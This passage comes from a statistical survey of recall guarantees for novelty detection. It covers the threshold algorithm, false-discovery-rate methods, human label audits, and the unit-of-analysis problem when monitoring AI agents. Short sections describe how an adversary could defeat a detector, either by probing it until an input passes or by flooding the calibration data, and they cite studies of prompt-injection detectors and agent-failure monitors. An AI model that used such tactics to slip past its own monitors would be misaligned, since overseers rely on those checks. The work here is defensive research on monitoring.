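The theorem holds for any detector, including a useless one, because it doesn't limit the false alarm rate. If novel and familiar inputs have the same scores, the only way to catch 95% of the novel ones is to flag 95% of everything. But the operator can estimate the false alarm rate before using the threshold, by counting the reference inputs whose scores exceed it.

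Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm on eight real datasets, treating some classes as familiar and the others as novel. They aimed for 95% recall and gave the algorithm the true novel share, α. They scored Tiny ImageNet images by a neural network's confidence in its label and used an isolation forest for the other datasets. The table shows the results for a true novel share of 10%, and the last column shows the results when they used 10.8% for α instead.

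| Dataset | Inputs per sample | Recall | False alarm rate | False alarm rate with α set to 10.8% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shuttle | 8,777 | 95.2% | 0.2% | 17.4% |
| Page blocks | 1,112 | 90.5% | 18.8% | 25.4% |
| Optical digits | 1,492 | 90.8% | 23.1% | 29.6% |
| Letter recognition | 802 | 89.8% | 23.6% | 30.5% |
| Landsat | 1,600 | 90.2% | 34.8% | 42.6% |
| Covertype | 10,000 | 91.9% | 79.0% | 81.6% |
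| MNIST | 10,000 | 93.6% | 34.0% | 42.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5,263 | 91.2% | 63.8% | 67.8% |

Average recall was close to the target everywhere, even though all of these samples are far smaller than the theorem requires. The false alarm rate varied widely, from 0.06% to 85.05% on the first six datasets across all the novel shares tested, and was worst on Covertype. A system that flags 79% of familiar inputs to catch 92% of novel ones is little better than one that flags at random. The 2018 paper reported a narrower range, 3.6% to 26.9%, with different sample sizes.

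### Why an upper bound is enough

Few operators know α exactly, but the guarantee also holds if they enter an upper bound, α′. The algorithm then subtracts too little of the familiar distribution, leaving a mixture of novel and familiar inputs. If the familiar inputs tend to score lower than the novel ones, they lower the threshold, which can only increase recall.

The proof therefore requires the detector to be admissible, which means it flags at least as large a fraction of deployment inputs as of reference inputs at every threshold. An operator can check this without labels, apart from sampling error, because it depends only on the two measured curves. The condition fails when the scores of novel inputs cluster in the middle of the familiar range, as the simulated adversary's did in the particle-collision experiments. Familiar inputs are then more likely than novel ones to exceed a high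 threshold, and overstating α could raise the threshold.

A loose upper bound reduces the data required but causes more false alarms, because the theorem uses the bound α′ in place of the true share α. With a bound of 20%, the operator needs 71,000 inputs per sample even if the true share is 10%. When Liu and colleagues overstated α by 0.2 to 1 percentage points on the first six datasets, recall rose by 0.1 to 4.7 points and the false alarm rate rose by up to 24.6 points. The largest such increase in the 2018 experiments was 33.6 points.

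These tests used novel shares of 10% or more, and the same absolute error does more harm when novelty is rarer. Suppose a perfect detector scores every novel input above every familiar one, and the true novel share is 5%. If the operator enters 6%, a sixth of the calculated "novel" distribution consists of familiar inputs. The algorithm allows at most 5% of that distribution to fall below the threshold. That 5% contains only 30% of the familiar inputs, so the algorithm flags the other 70%. If the operator enters 10%, it flags 90% of them. With perfect separation and unlimited data, overstating the true share α is harmless only up to α/(1 − q), where q is the proportion allowed below the threshold. In this example, that limit is 5.26%.

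A bound of 100% is always valid, but it makes the calculated novel distribution the same as the whole deployment distribution, so the system flags 95% of all traffic.

### Why unlabelled data can't supply the bound

The guarantee needs an upper bound on α, but Blanchard and colleagues' proof shows that, for inputs such as images, the reference and deployment samples can give only a lower bound. In 2018, Liu and colleagues wrote that they believed a method for finding a tight upper bound was possible. In the 2022 paper, they cite the proof and conclude that the upper bound has to come from another source, such as an expert who knows the streams or an inspection of a sample of deployment inputs.

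An operator might be tempted to enter an estimate of α instead, but most estimators aim for the minimum novel share, α0. Suppose the true share is 10%, half of the novel inputs score exactly like familiar ones, and the other half score higher. The scores then show a novel share of only 5%. If the operator enters 5%, the algorithm recovers the distribution of the high-scoring half and sets a threshold that catches 95% of it. Let the false alarm rate at that threshold be 10%. In a sample of 10,000 the results are:

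| Inputs | Number | Flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Novel, high-scoring | 500 | 475 |
| Novel, scoring like familiar inputs | 500 | 50 |
| Familiar | 9,000 | 900 |

The algorithm reports 95% recall, but the system catches 525 of the 1,000 novel inputs, or 52.5%. Larger samples would only bring the result closer to 52.5%, and nothing in the two samples would reveal the mistake.

The same arithmetic applies to any error in α. If the operator enters α̂ instead of the true α, and the false alarm rate at the resulting threshold is f, then with unlimited data

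recall = (α̂/α) · (1 − q) + (1 − α̂/α) · f.

In the earlier example, Best Bin Estimation returned 8.1% for a true share of 10%. With a false alarm rate of 10%, that error would lower recall from 95% to about 79%. An estimator that errs low, such as the ROC slope, therefore leads to more missed novel inputs, and one that errs high leads to more false alarms.

Knowing the true share would restore the guarantee in the 10,000-input example, but the threshold would be nearly useless. To catch 950 of the 1,000 novel inputs, the system would have to flag at least 450 of the 500 novel inputs that look familiar. Knowing the share doesn't help the detector's score separate those 500 from the familiar inputs, so the system would also have to flag at least 90% of the familiar inputs.

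Liu and colleagues compared five estimators on the first six datasets and also used the estimated shares to set thresholds. In general, as the datasets got larger, recall approached 95% and the false alarm rate approached the rate obtained with the true α. The spy method's overestimates caused many false alarms. On Covertype, isolation-forest scores led to high false alarm rates even with the true α.

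They call the combination of an estimator and their algorithm effective for real-world data, and the averages support that for datasets like these. But an operator can't tell from unlabelled samples whether the hidden part of the novel inputs is small, so the combination doesn't guarantee that most novel inputs are caught.

### Limiting the share of false alarms among flagged inputs

Many methods guarantee a limit on the false discovery rate, the average fraction of flagged inputs that are familiar, without needing a bound on α. For the detector with 90% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, the false discovery rate is about two-thirds when 5% of inputs are novel. Lowering it to 10% with the same recall would require a false alarm rate of about 0.5%.

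The standard tool is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which works on p-values such as the conformal ones described earlier. For a batch of m inputs and a target rate c, it finds the largest number k such that at least k inputs have p-values of c · k/m or less, and flags those inputs. Suppose m is 10,000, c is 10% and k is 200. The cutoff is then 0.002. At most about 20 familiar inputs would have p-values that small by chance, which is 10% of the 200 flagged.

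If the batch contains 500 novel inputs, flagging 180 of them along with 20 familiar ones meets the target with a recall of 36%. Flagging nothing also meets it, because an empty list has no false discoveries by definition.

*Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee* (Marandon, Lei and colleagues, 2022) introduces AdaDetect, a method that uses the deployment sample to improve the scores. AdaDetect splits the reference sample in two and trains a classifier to tell the first part from a pool that combines the second part with the deployment inputs. Novel inputs occur only in the pool, so a good classifier gives them high scores. The p-values stay valid because training treats the second part of the reference sample exactly like the deployment inputs.

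The guarantee covers only false discoveries, though the procedure is also designed to maximize recall. Marandon and colleagues prove that its recall can approach that of the best possible test, but even that test may miss most novel inputs if they resemble familiar ones.

The operator may also need many reference inputs. With a target of 10%, flagging only one input in a batch of 10,000 requires a p-value of 0.00001 or less, which takes about 100,000 reference inputs. If many inputs in the batch are clearly novel, the p-value cutoff is higher and far fewer reference inputs are enough.

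*Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2026) presents a method that avoids splitting the reference sample. It gives each input an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 for familiar inputs, so a large value is evidence of novelty. One test treated harmless prompts to a language model as familiar and malicious ones as novel. Each of 1,000 trials used 2,000 harmless reference prompts and a batch of 100 new prompts, 20 of them malicious. The paper's theorem limits false discoveries at whatever level the operator chooses, and the test used levels from 10% to 40%. Measuring how many malicious prompts the method found required labeled prompts. A version of the method also handles background shift, but the operator has to know how the familiar distribution has changed.

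Recall can be very low even when false discoveries are under control. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) shows this in an experiment with batches of 1,000 inputs and two kinds of anomaly score.

| Novel share | False discoveries, first score | Recall, first score | False discoveries, second score | Recall, second score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 8.0% | 11.9% | 9.8% | 21.7% |
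| 15% | 14.2% | 47.7% | 15.5% | 59.4% |
| 20% | 14.2% | 66.8% | 15.3% | 79.9% |

When 10% of inputs were novel, more than 90% of the alarms based on the first score were correct, but the method missed 88% of the novel inputs. Recall rose steeply with the novel share, so an operator who measured it in a period with many novel inputs would overestimate it for a period with fewer. With a fixed threshold, recall depends only on how the novel inputs score, not on their share.

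These methods suit an operator whose main burden is reviewing alarms. For example, a taxonomist who checks the images BugID rejects would waste little time on known stoneflies. But the guarantee doesn't limit how many unknown animals enter the counts, so it wouldn't help a scientist who needs to know that few have.

### Detectors trained on unlabelled traffic

Other work uses the deployment sample to train a better detector. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same mixture equation and presents a two-stage method called SAL (Separate And Learn).

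In the first stage, SAL selects candidates, which are inputs likely to be novel. It trains a classifier on labelled familiar inputs, then calculates a gradient for each deployment input, which describes how training on that input would change the classifier's parameters. It subtracts the average gradient of the familiar inputs and finds the direction in which the results vary most. Inputs beyond a cutoff in that direction become candidates. The cutoff is set so that, for example, 95% of familiar inputs fall below it. In the second stage, SAL trains a detector to separate the candidates from the familiar inputs.

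Du and colleagues prove limits on the fraction of novel inputs that the first stage misses and on the final detector's error. These limits are tight only if the samples are large, the classifier fits the familiar inputs well, and the deployment and familiar distributions differ enough in their gradients. One version of the last condition requires the difference to exceed a quantity that includes 1.011 · √α. To confirm this, an operator would need an upper bound on α, which is the same information the threshold algorithm lacks.

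When the novel inputs were pictures of textures, the first stage missed 17% of them with CIFAR-10 as the source of familiar pictures and 30% with CIFAR-100. The final detector missed an average of 1.9% of novel inputs across five datasets, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar source, a novel share of 10%, and a threshold that passed 95% of familiar inputs. The best earlier method missed 7.8%. In each of these tests, the novel inputs came from the same dataset as those in the unlabelled training traffic.

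So training on deployment traffic can greatly raise recall at a given false alarm rate. But Du and colleagues set the threshold on familiar inputs, which fixes the false alarm rate and lets recall vary with the novel inputs. An operator could use SAL's scores in the threshold algorithm. That would reduce the false alarms needed to guarantee a given recall, but the operator would still have to supply an upper bound on α.

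### Why the novel inputs must stay the same

Even with a correct α, the guarantee covers only future novel inputs from the same distribution, P1, as those in the deployment sample. It still holds if the share of novel inputs changes, because the threshold depends on the distribution of their scores, not on how many arrive.

Liu and colleagues point out that operators can use smaller samples if they calibrate on data with an unusually high novel share. BugID's operator could set the threshold using images from streams where half of the animals are unknown, then apply it in streams where 10% are unknown. This would take about 7,900 images per sample instead of 315,000. The method works only if the same unknown species occur in the same proportions in both kinds of stream, and if the known stoneflies follow P0 in both.

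A change in the mix of novel inputs can break the guarantee even if α stays the same. In an invented example, 90% of unknown animals are mayflies and 10% are stoneflies that resemble *Calineuria*. The threshold catches 98% of the mayflies and 68% of the stoneflies, so overall recall is 95%. If the season changes and stoneflies become 60% of the unknown animals, recall drops to 80%.

The guarantee is also an average over all kinds of novel input. If one kind makes up 5% of novel inputs, the system could miss every input of that kind and still meet a 95% target. If that kind is the dangerous one, the operator needs a separate guarantee for it.

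Recalculating the threshold on recent traffic would adjust it for such changes, but each recalculation requires a new sample and a new upper bound on α. Letting a detector update itself from its own decisions is riskier. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested detectors that add the most novel-looking inputs to a stored collection of novel examples. When novel inputs arrived in bursts and made up 1% of the traffic, familiar inputs typically made up more than 90% of the collection within a few batches. In all 96 settings tested, the updating detector ranked inputs worse than a version that never updated.

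If the familiar inputs also change, an operator who insists on limiting the false alarm rate has to give up recall. Balachandran proves this with two situations that produce identical traffic. Suppose 10% of familiar inputs used to exceed a certain score, and 1,450 of 10,000 deployment inputs now exceed it. In the first situation, all the inputs are familiar but have drifted. In the second, 950 of the 1,450 are familiar and the other 500 are novel inputs distributed exactly like them.

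A rule that keeps the false alarm rate at 10% in the first situation can flag at most 1,000 inputs. In the second, it can't tell the 1,450 apart, so it catches at most 1,000/1,450, or 69%, of the novel inputs. For a false alarm limit f, the general ceiling is

f / (α + f · (1 − α)),

which falls to 36% at a novel share of 20%. Balachandran's own method for correcting the threshold kept the false alarm rate within its 10% limit in all 1,695 tests with drift. It retained a median of 67% of the recall that a threshold set with labels would have achieved.

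Adversaries cause a more basic problem because they can choose their inputs after the operator has set the threshold. Liu and colleagues say such a guarantee makes no sense in adversarial settings, since no fixed P1 exists. An attacker who can see whether an input was blocked can keep changing it until one version passes, then send only that version. Recall on the attacker's inputs would then fall to zero, however large the calibration samples were.

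Even without such a search, a threshold that works for one kind of attack may not work for another. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) set each detector's threshold using one set of malicious and harmless prompts, then tested the detector on other kinds of prompts. Performance depended strongly on the kind of prompt, and no family of detectors was best on all of them.

An attacker can also interfere with the calibration. Suppose they flood the deployment sample with obviously strange inputs. These make up 97% of the novel inputs, and the real attack makes up the other 3%. A threshold that catches 95% of the novel inputs can then miss the entire attack. The 95% figure would be correct for that sample, but once the flood stops, the only novel inputs left would come from the attack, and the threshold could catch none of them.

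## How much do human labels add?

If people label a few hundred randomly chosen deployment inputs, the operator can put an upper bound on the novel share, α. Unlabelled samples can't provide that bound, however many there are. A few dozen labelled novel inputs are enough to set an alarm threshold with guaranteed recall. Finding them takes the most work, because at a novel share of 1% a random audit finds, on average, only one per hundred labels.

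### An upper bound from a random audit

Suppose BugID's operator picks 300 deployment images at random, and a taxonomist finds that each shows one of the nine known stoneflies. If 1% of inputs were novel, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. The operator can therefore be 95% confident that α is below 1%.

When an audit of n inputs finds nothing novel, the upper limit on the share of novel inputs is 1 − δ^(1/n), where δ is the permitted error probability. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. At 95% confidence the limit is close to 3/n, which medical researchers call the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that people who treat this limit as an estimate can overestimate how common a side effect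 is.

If the audit finds x novel inputs, the exact upper limit is the share u at which the chance of finding x or fewer is 5%:

Σ C(n, i) · u^i · (1 − u)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to x.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs from n. A two-sided 95% interval uses 2.5% in place of 5%, and its lower end is the share at which the chance of finding x or more is 2.5%.

| Novel inputs among 300 | Observed share | Upper limit, 95% confidence | Two-sided 95% interval |
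|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0% | 0.99% | 0% to 1.2% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 0.01% to 1.8% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.6% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| 15 | 5% | 7.6% | 2.8% to 8.1% |

A label carries information that the input alone lacks, so Blanchard and colleagues' impossibility proof doesn't apply here. With a single correctly labelled larva, the operator could distinguish the all-familiar stream in their proof from the all-novel one. The audit needs no reference sample and no assumption about the novel distribution, P1, and a background shift doesn't affect it. But it covers only the traffic from which the operator drew the 300 inputs.

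An operator could enter the audit's upper limit as α in the threshold algorithm of Liu and colleagues, but overstating a small α causes many false alarms. If the true share is 5% and the operator enters the 7.6% from the table, an algorithm set to catch 95% of novel inputs would also flag about 85% of familiar ones, even with a perfect detector. The operator would need about 18,600 labels to lower the limit to 5.26%, where the overstatement would be harmless. About 930 of the labeled inputs would be novel, and the operator could use their scores directly to set the threshold.

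### Setting the threshold from labelled novel inputs

Take k labelled novel inputs, find the lowest anomaly score among them, and flag every input that scores at least that high. Recall can fall below 1 − q only if all k inputs miss the lowest-scoring fraction q of the novel distribution. Each one does so with probability 1 − q, so the confidence that recall is at least 1 − q is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

To be 95% confident of 90% recall, the operator needs 29 labelled novel inputs, and for 95% recall, 59. The rule works with any detector, provided the labelled inputs are drawn at random from P1 and were not used to train the detector.

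If 1% of inputs are novel, finding 29 novel inputs takes about 2,900 random labels on average, and finding 59 takes about 5,900. An audit of 2,900 inputs may contain fewer than 29 novel ones, so the operator can keep labelling until the 29th appears or budget about 3,800 labels for a 95% chance of finding 29. For the same 90% recall, the unlabelled method requires 34.6 million inputs per sample and an upper bound on α.

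The guarantee can lead to many false alarms because the threshold depends on the single lowest score. If 5% of novel inputs score exactly like familiar ones, there is a 77% chance that at least one of the 29 does, in which case the system would typically flag half or more of the familiar inputs.

With more labels, the operator can choose a less extreme threshold. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) gives the general rule. With k labelled novel inputs, the operator can use the r-th lowest score as the threshold if the chance that fewer than r of them fall in the lowest-scoring fraction q of all novel inputs is at most 5%. The table shows the gain when familiar and novel scores are normally distributed with means of 0 and 3 respectively, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The target is 90% recall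 with 95% confidence, and the last two columns give medians.

| Labelled novel inputs | Random labels at a 1% share | Score used | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 29 | 2,900 | Lowest | 97.6% | 15.5% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5th lowest | 95.3% | 9.3% |
| 300 | 30,000 | 22nd lowest | 92.8% | 6.2% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Exact 10% point | 90.0% | 4.3% |

If the threshold is set at the 30th lowest score among 300 labelled novel inputs, which misses about 10% of them, the true miss rate will exceed 10% about half the time. Tong and colleagues demonstrated this problem with a 5% limit on 1,000 simulated datasets. In about half of the datasets, thresholds that met the limit on the labelled data exceeded it on the full distribution, and five-fold cross-validation did no better.

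### Why labels on flagged inputs aren't enough

Many operators already have labels on the inputs their system flags, because someone reviews the alarms. These labels show how many alarms are real but not how many novel inputs the system missed. With the detector that raises 1,400 alarms per 10,000 inputs, 450 of them real, a reviewer would see the same 450 whether the other 8,600 inputs contained 50 novel ones or 5,000. Recall would be 90% in the first case and 8% in the second.

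These labels also mislead an operator who uses them to set a new threshold. Every novel input among them scored above the old threshold, so even the lowest of those scores is above it. Repeating the process would keep raising the threshold.

To measure recall, the operator can also label a random fraction p of the unflagged inputs and count each novel input in that sample 1/p times. With p at 20%, the reviewer labels 1,720 of the 8,600 unflagged inputs and finds 10 novel ones on average. Each counts five times, which gives the correct total of 50 missed novel inputs. A sample with 6 novel inputs would give an estimated recall of 94%, and one with 14 would give 87%.

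Labelling a larger share of borderline inputs makes the estimate more precise. Suppose 40 of the 50 missed inputs are among the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged ones. The operator could label half of those 1,000, counting each novel input twice, and a tenth of the remaining 7,600, counting each novel input ten times. This takes 1,260 labels, and the estimated number of missed inputs has a standard error of about 11. Spreading the same number of labels evenly over all unflagged inputs would give a standard error of about 17.

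In *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020) developed this approach for rare events in large datasets. In one case, biologists wanted to find at least 90% of the frames with hummingbirds in nine months of flower videos. Fewer than 0.1% of the 1.4 billion frames had one, so nearly all labels on random frames would be wasted. Their method, SUPG, chooses frames to label with probability proportional to the square root of a classifier's score. They found that making the probability proportional to the score itself was usually no better than sampling at random. They also mix in some random frames in case the score is misleading.

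SUPG's guarantee relies on a large-sample approximation. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) found cases where SUPG missed its target more than 75% of the time, when the user had allowed a 10% failure rate. The paper's alternative, BARGAIN, has guarantees for finite samples, but the paper also proves that no method of this kind can always guarantee recall and keep false alarms low when there are few events.

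Recall is hard to guarantee because a huge number of low-scoring inputs can include many novel ones, even if only a small fraction are novel. Suppose a million inputs include 500 novel ones with high scores and 990,000 low-scoring inputs, of which 0.1% are novel. A rule that ignores the low-scoring inputs misses 990 novel ones, so its recall is at most 34%. Yet a random sample of 1,000 low-scoring inputs has a 37% chance of containing no novel ones. To avoid flagging almost everything, BARGAIN lets the user ignore score ranges where the density of novel inputs is below a chosen level. The recall guarantee then fails if those ranges contain many novel inputs.

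### Labelling as the traffic arrives

A system in continuous use needs a guarantee that holds every time the operator updates the threshold. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) start by sending every input to an expert. Once they have enough labelled novel inputs, they calculate a threshold that keeps the upper confidence limit on the miss rate within the target. From then on, the expert labels every flagged input and a random 20% of the rest, and they recalculate the threshold after each input.

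The miss rate provably stays within the limit at all times if the distributions of familiar and novel inputs don't change. In simulations with a 5% limit, the number of inputs the expert had to label before the first usable threshold depended on what share of inputs were novel.

| Novel share | Inputs labelled before the first threshold | Novel inputs among them, on average |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 |
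| 5% | 7,054 | 353 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 |

The method needs about 354 labeled novel inputs, regardless of what share of all inputs is novel. A single fixed threshold would need only 32 for the same 95% recall at the 80% confidence used in these simulations. Most of the extra labels are needed for a guarantee that covers every threshold at every moment. The figure of 354 is an underestimate, because the simulations used smaller constants than the proof requires.

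Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, also use the labels to retrain the detector, which reduces false alarms. In one test with CIFAR-10 pictures as the familiar inputs, the share of these pictures that passed without review ended up more than 40% higher than when only the threshold changed. But when they switched to novel inputs that were harder to recognise, the miss rate temporarily exceeded its 5% limit. It rose further than with a fixed detector because retraining had specialised the detector in the earlier novel inputs. Their proof covers a stricter version of the method, which sets each threshold using only labels collected after the latest retraining.

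### How the number of labels grows

An algorithm that chooses which inputs to label may need far fewer labels than a random audit. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David, 2026) studies labelling by an expert who can confirm that an input is familiar but never that it is novel. When the algorithm asks about a familiar input, the expert confirms it with probability ω. If the algorithm gets no answer, the input could be novel, or the expert could have failed to recognise a familiar one.

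The algorithm starts with a set of candidate rules for separating familiar from novel inputs, one of which must be perfect. It discards rules that accept too much of the traffic, asks only about inputs on which the remaining rules disagree, and drops any rule that rejects a confirmed familiar input. If it knows α, the number of requests needed to get the error rate below ε is at most of the order of

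ln(1/ε) · θ² · (d · ln θ + ln ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ω.

Again, d is the flexibility of the set of rules, and θ measures how quickly the region of disagreement grows as rules become less alike. The number of label requests depends on the error rate only through logarithms, so cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% takes roughly 50% more requests. With random labelling, the same cut would take about ten times as many labels. If α is unknown, the algorithm needs additional requests, whose number grows with 1/(1 − α)², a small factor when novelty is rare.

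An operator can't use the formula to plan how many labels to request. With d at 10, θ at 2 and an expert who always confirms familiar inputs, the constants in the proof allow about 830,000 requests for a 1% error rate. The theorem also assumes separability, meaning that a perfect rule exists, and Mansouri and colleagues leave open the case where none does.

Labels from an earlier environment may not help either. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study a classifier that returns a set of possible labels for each input. They want the set to contain the correct label at least 90% of the time for each class. If one of the classes is "novel", this amounts to 90% recall for that class. The operator has labelled data from the old environment and unlimited unlabelled inputs from the new one, but the relationship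 between inputs and labels may have changed in any way.

They prove that two situations can then produce identical data but need different thresholds. Suppose 20% of the new traffic falls in region A and another 5% consists of novel inputs in region B. Everything in A is familiar in the first situation and novel in the second. In the second, A contains 80% of the novel inputs, so a rule with 90% recall must flag at least 87.5% of A. Because the data are identical, the rule flags just as much of A in the first situation, where those flags are all false alarms and make up at least 17.5% of the traffic. More unlabelled data wouldn't lower that minimum.

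Han and colleagues use labels from the new environment to set a threshold for each class, with much the same ranking rule as Tong and colleagues. The total number of labels needed to get all K thresholds within ε of their ideal values grows in proportion to K · log K / ε², and no method that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can do better. For 60 classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, the method needs at least 74 labels from each class to set any useful threshold for it, or 4,440 labels in all. Random labelling needs more labels if some classes are rare. In a simulation with 345 classes whose frequencies differed by up to a factor of ten, 31,395 random labels left 59% of the classes without a usable threshold.

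Their experiments show why an average can mislead. A classifier calibrated on clip art and applied to photographs included the correct label in its set of predicted labels 98.1% of the time overall, but only 19.2% for the worst class. Separate thresholds based on the old labels raised the worst class to 86.4%. When the researchers moved an action-recognition system to a different dataset and sensor, separate thresholds left its worst class near zero. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) uses new labels to learn where an old classifier is unreliable. This improves results for difficult inputs, but the guarantee covers only the average.

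### When the auditor makes mistakes

All of these methods depend on the auditor recognising novel inputs. If the auditor misses half of them, finding none in 300 shows only that α is below 2%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes a similar point about drug trials, where a report of no side effects means little unless researchers looked for them thoroughly.

Mislabeling familiar inputs as novel matters most when novel inputs are rare. If 1% of inputs are novel, an auditor who catches all of them but also labels 1% of familiar inputs as novel will produce a "novel" group that is about half familiar. If the operator sets the threshold at the lowest score among 29 inputs from that group, the system will flag about 94% of familiar inputs. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) adjusts the ranking rule to account for wrong labels, which makes the threshold less extreme.

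Mistakes are more dangerous when the auditor and the detector miss the same novel inputs, and labelling more inputs wouldn't reveal the problem. If both miss half of the novel inputs, the effect is much the same as entering half the true α. With a 10% false alarm rate, a threshold that catches 90% of the novel inputs the auditor recognised catches only 50% of all novel inputs.

An operator can test the auditor by mixing in inputs already known to be novel. If the auditor catches all 59 of them, the detection rate for that kind of input is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. Sometimes nobody can tell whether an input is novel, as with the moths that entomologists couldn't identify from camera pictures. The operator can then count undecided inputs as novel for the upper limit on the novel share and as familiar for the lower limit. With 3 novel and 30 undecided inputs among 300, the upper limit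 is 14.4% and the lower limit is 0.3%, each at 95% confidence.

BugID's auditor can compare each animal with a list of nine taxa. No auditor could read the trillions of words used to train a language model, and the developer may keep them secret. Even if an auditor can search the training data and doesn't find a prompt's exact wording, the model may have been trained on something similar. An operator can instead list the uses the system was tested for and ask the auditor whether each input belongs to one of them. The audit then measures the share of inputs outside the tested uses, which may be much larger than the share outside the training data.

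## What changes when the system being monitored is an agent?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools. It runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, sometimes hundreds of times. BugID, by contrast, handles each picture independently. An agent's operator has to decide what counts as one input before estimating the novel share, α, and that choice can change α more than tenfold.

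### Requests, tool calls and whole runs

Suppose a coding agent completes 1,000 runs in a week. In each of 950 runs, it fixes a bug with 10 tool calls. In each of the other 50, it migrates a database, a task nobody tested it on, with 100 tool calls. Ten of those 100 calls use an unfamiliar database tool, and the other 90 open files or run commands as in any other run. In half of the 50 migration runs, the user asked for a migration. In the rest, the user asked the agent to "finish the setup", a common request.

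| Unit | Novel | Total | Novel share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opening request | 25 | 1,000 | 2.5% |
| Tool call, judged alone | 500 | 14,500 | 3.4% |
| Whole run | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Tool call, judged by its run | 5,000 | 14,500 | 34% |

The last figure is so high because long runs contribute more tool calls. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the same problem in its analysis of 998,481 randomly sampled tool calls from the service through which other companies use Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't reliably link those calls into runs, so it studied each call alone, and tasks with many calls are over-represented. It can follow whole sessions of its own coding agent, Claude Code, but those sessions cover only one product.

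Judging calls one at a time also misses novel sequences of familiar steps. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) gives an example in which an agent looks up new music releases and then a rock chart. In the faulty version, the agent closes the music app between the two lookups, an ordinary step that makes no sense there. Advani first averaged the numerical representations of a run's steps and gave the result to standard anomaly detectors. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.69, while flagging every run in a balanced test would score 0.67.

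In principle, whole runs are a better unit than single steps. When all runs have the same length, the minimum novel share, α0, can't be higher for a randomly chosen step than for a whole run, because looking at one step discards information. But there are fewer runs than steps. No two long runs are identical, so the operator needs a classifier to compare them, and a poor classifier also discards information. The operator must also wait for runs to finish before scoring them.

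### How much 10,000 steps are worth

Steps in the same run share a user, a task and a set of files, so if one is unfamiliar, others probably are too. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this as the fraction of all variation that lies between runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the standard correction for n steps in runs of m steps each:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ).

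With 500 runs of 20 steps and a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between steps in the same run, the 10,000 steps carry as much information as about 950 independent ones. Confidence intervals are therefore 3.2 times as wide as they would be if all the steps were independent. Longer runs barely help, because the effective number of observations from one group can't exceed 1/ρ (*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, 2025). The limit here is two per run, so even 500 runs of 1,000 steps would carry only as much information as about 1,000 independent steps.

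The operator has to measure ρ for each flagging rule, since it varies widely. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) found a correlation of 0.077 between repeated agent runs on the same fact. At that value, the 10,000 steps would be equivalent to about 4,100 independent steps. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 when language models rated the same item ten times, which made the ten ratings equivalent to 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Neither study measured the correlation between steps within a run.

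Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into an exact binomial formula, because the correction is only an approximation. For a guaranteed bound, the operator can treat the fraction of steps flagged in each run as one observation. Hoeffding's inequality works for averages of any independent values between 0 and 1, so 500 independent runs of equal length give a margin of 6.1 percentage points, however strongly the steps within a run depend on each other. The margin for 10,000 independent inputs was 1.36 points. If a rule flags 2% of reference steps and 7% of deployment steps, the wider margin reduces the lower bound on α from 2.4% to zero.

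An operator with a large log can avoid most of this loss by drawing one random step from each of 10,000 randomly chosen runs. Taking all the runs of a few users would reduce precision again, because runs from the same user also tend to be similar. If 500 runs come from 50 users with ten runs each, and runs from the same user have a correlation of 0.2, the estimate is about as precise as one from 180 independent runs.

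The same miscounting can occur in red-teaming, where testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Kaur notes that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial.

### When the agent creates its own inputs

*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's run as an instruction followed by steps, each with a thought, an action and an observation. The observation depends on the action, so the agent partly determines what it sees next.

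This means α can change even if the users don't. Suppose each run takes 20 steps, and 2 of every 100 runs hit an unfamiliar error after step 10. If everything after the error is novel, 1% of all steps are novel. Then the operator installs a version of the agent that keeps trying for 60 steps after the error instead of 10. The novel share of steps rises to 5.7%, while the novel share of runs stays at 2%.

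A new version can also change what familiar runs look like, which is a background shift. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, calibrated a monitor on healthy runs of one model and applied it to another model with the same tasks and tools. The monitor ranked failed runs no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.527, and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the new model's runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. An operator should therefore take the reference sample from the version in use, with the same tools and settings.

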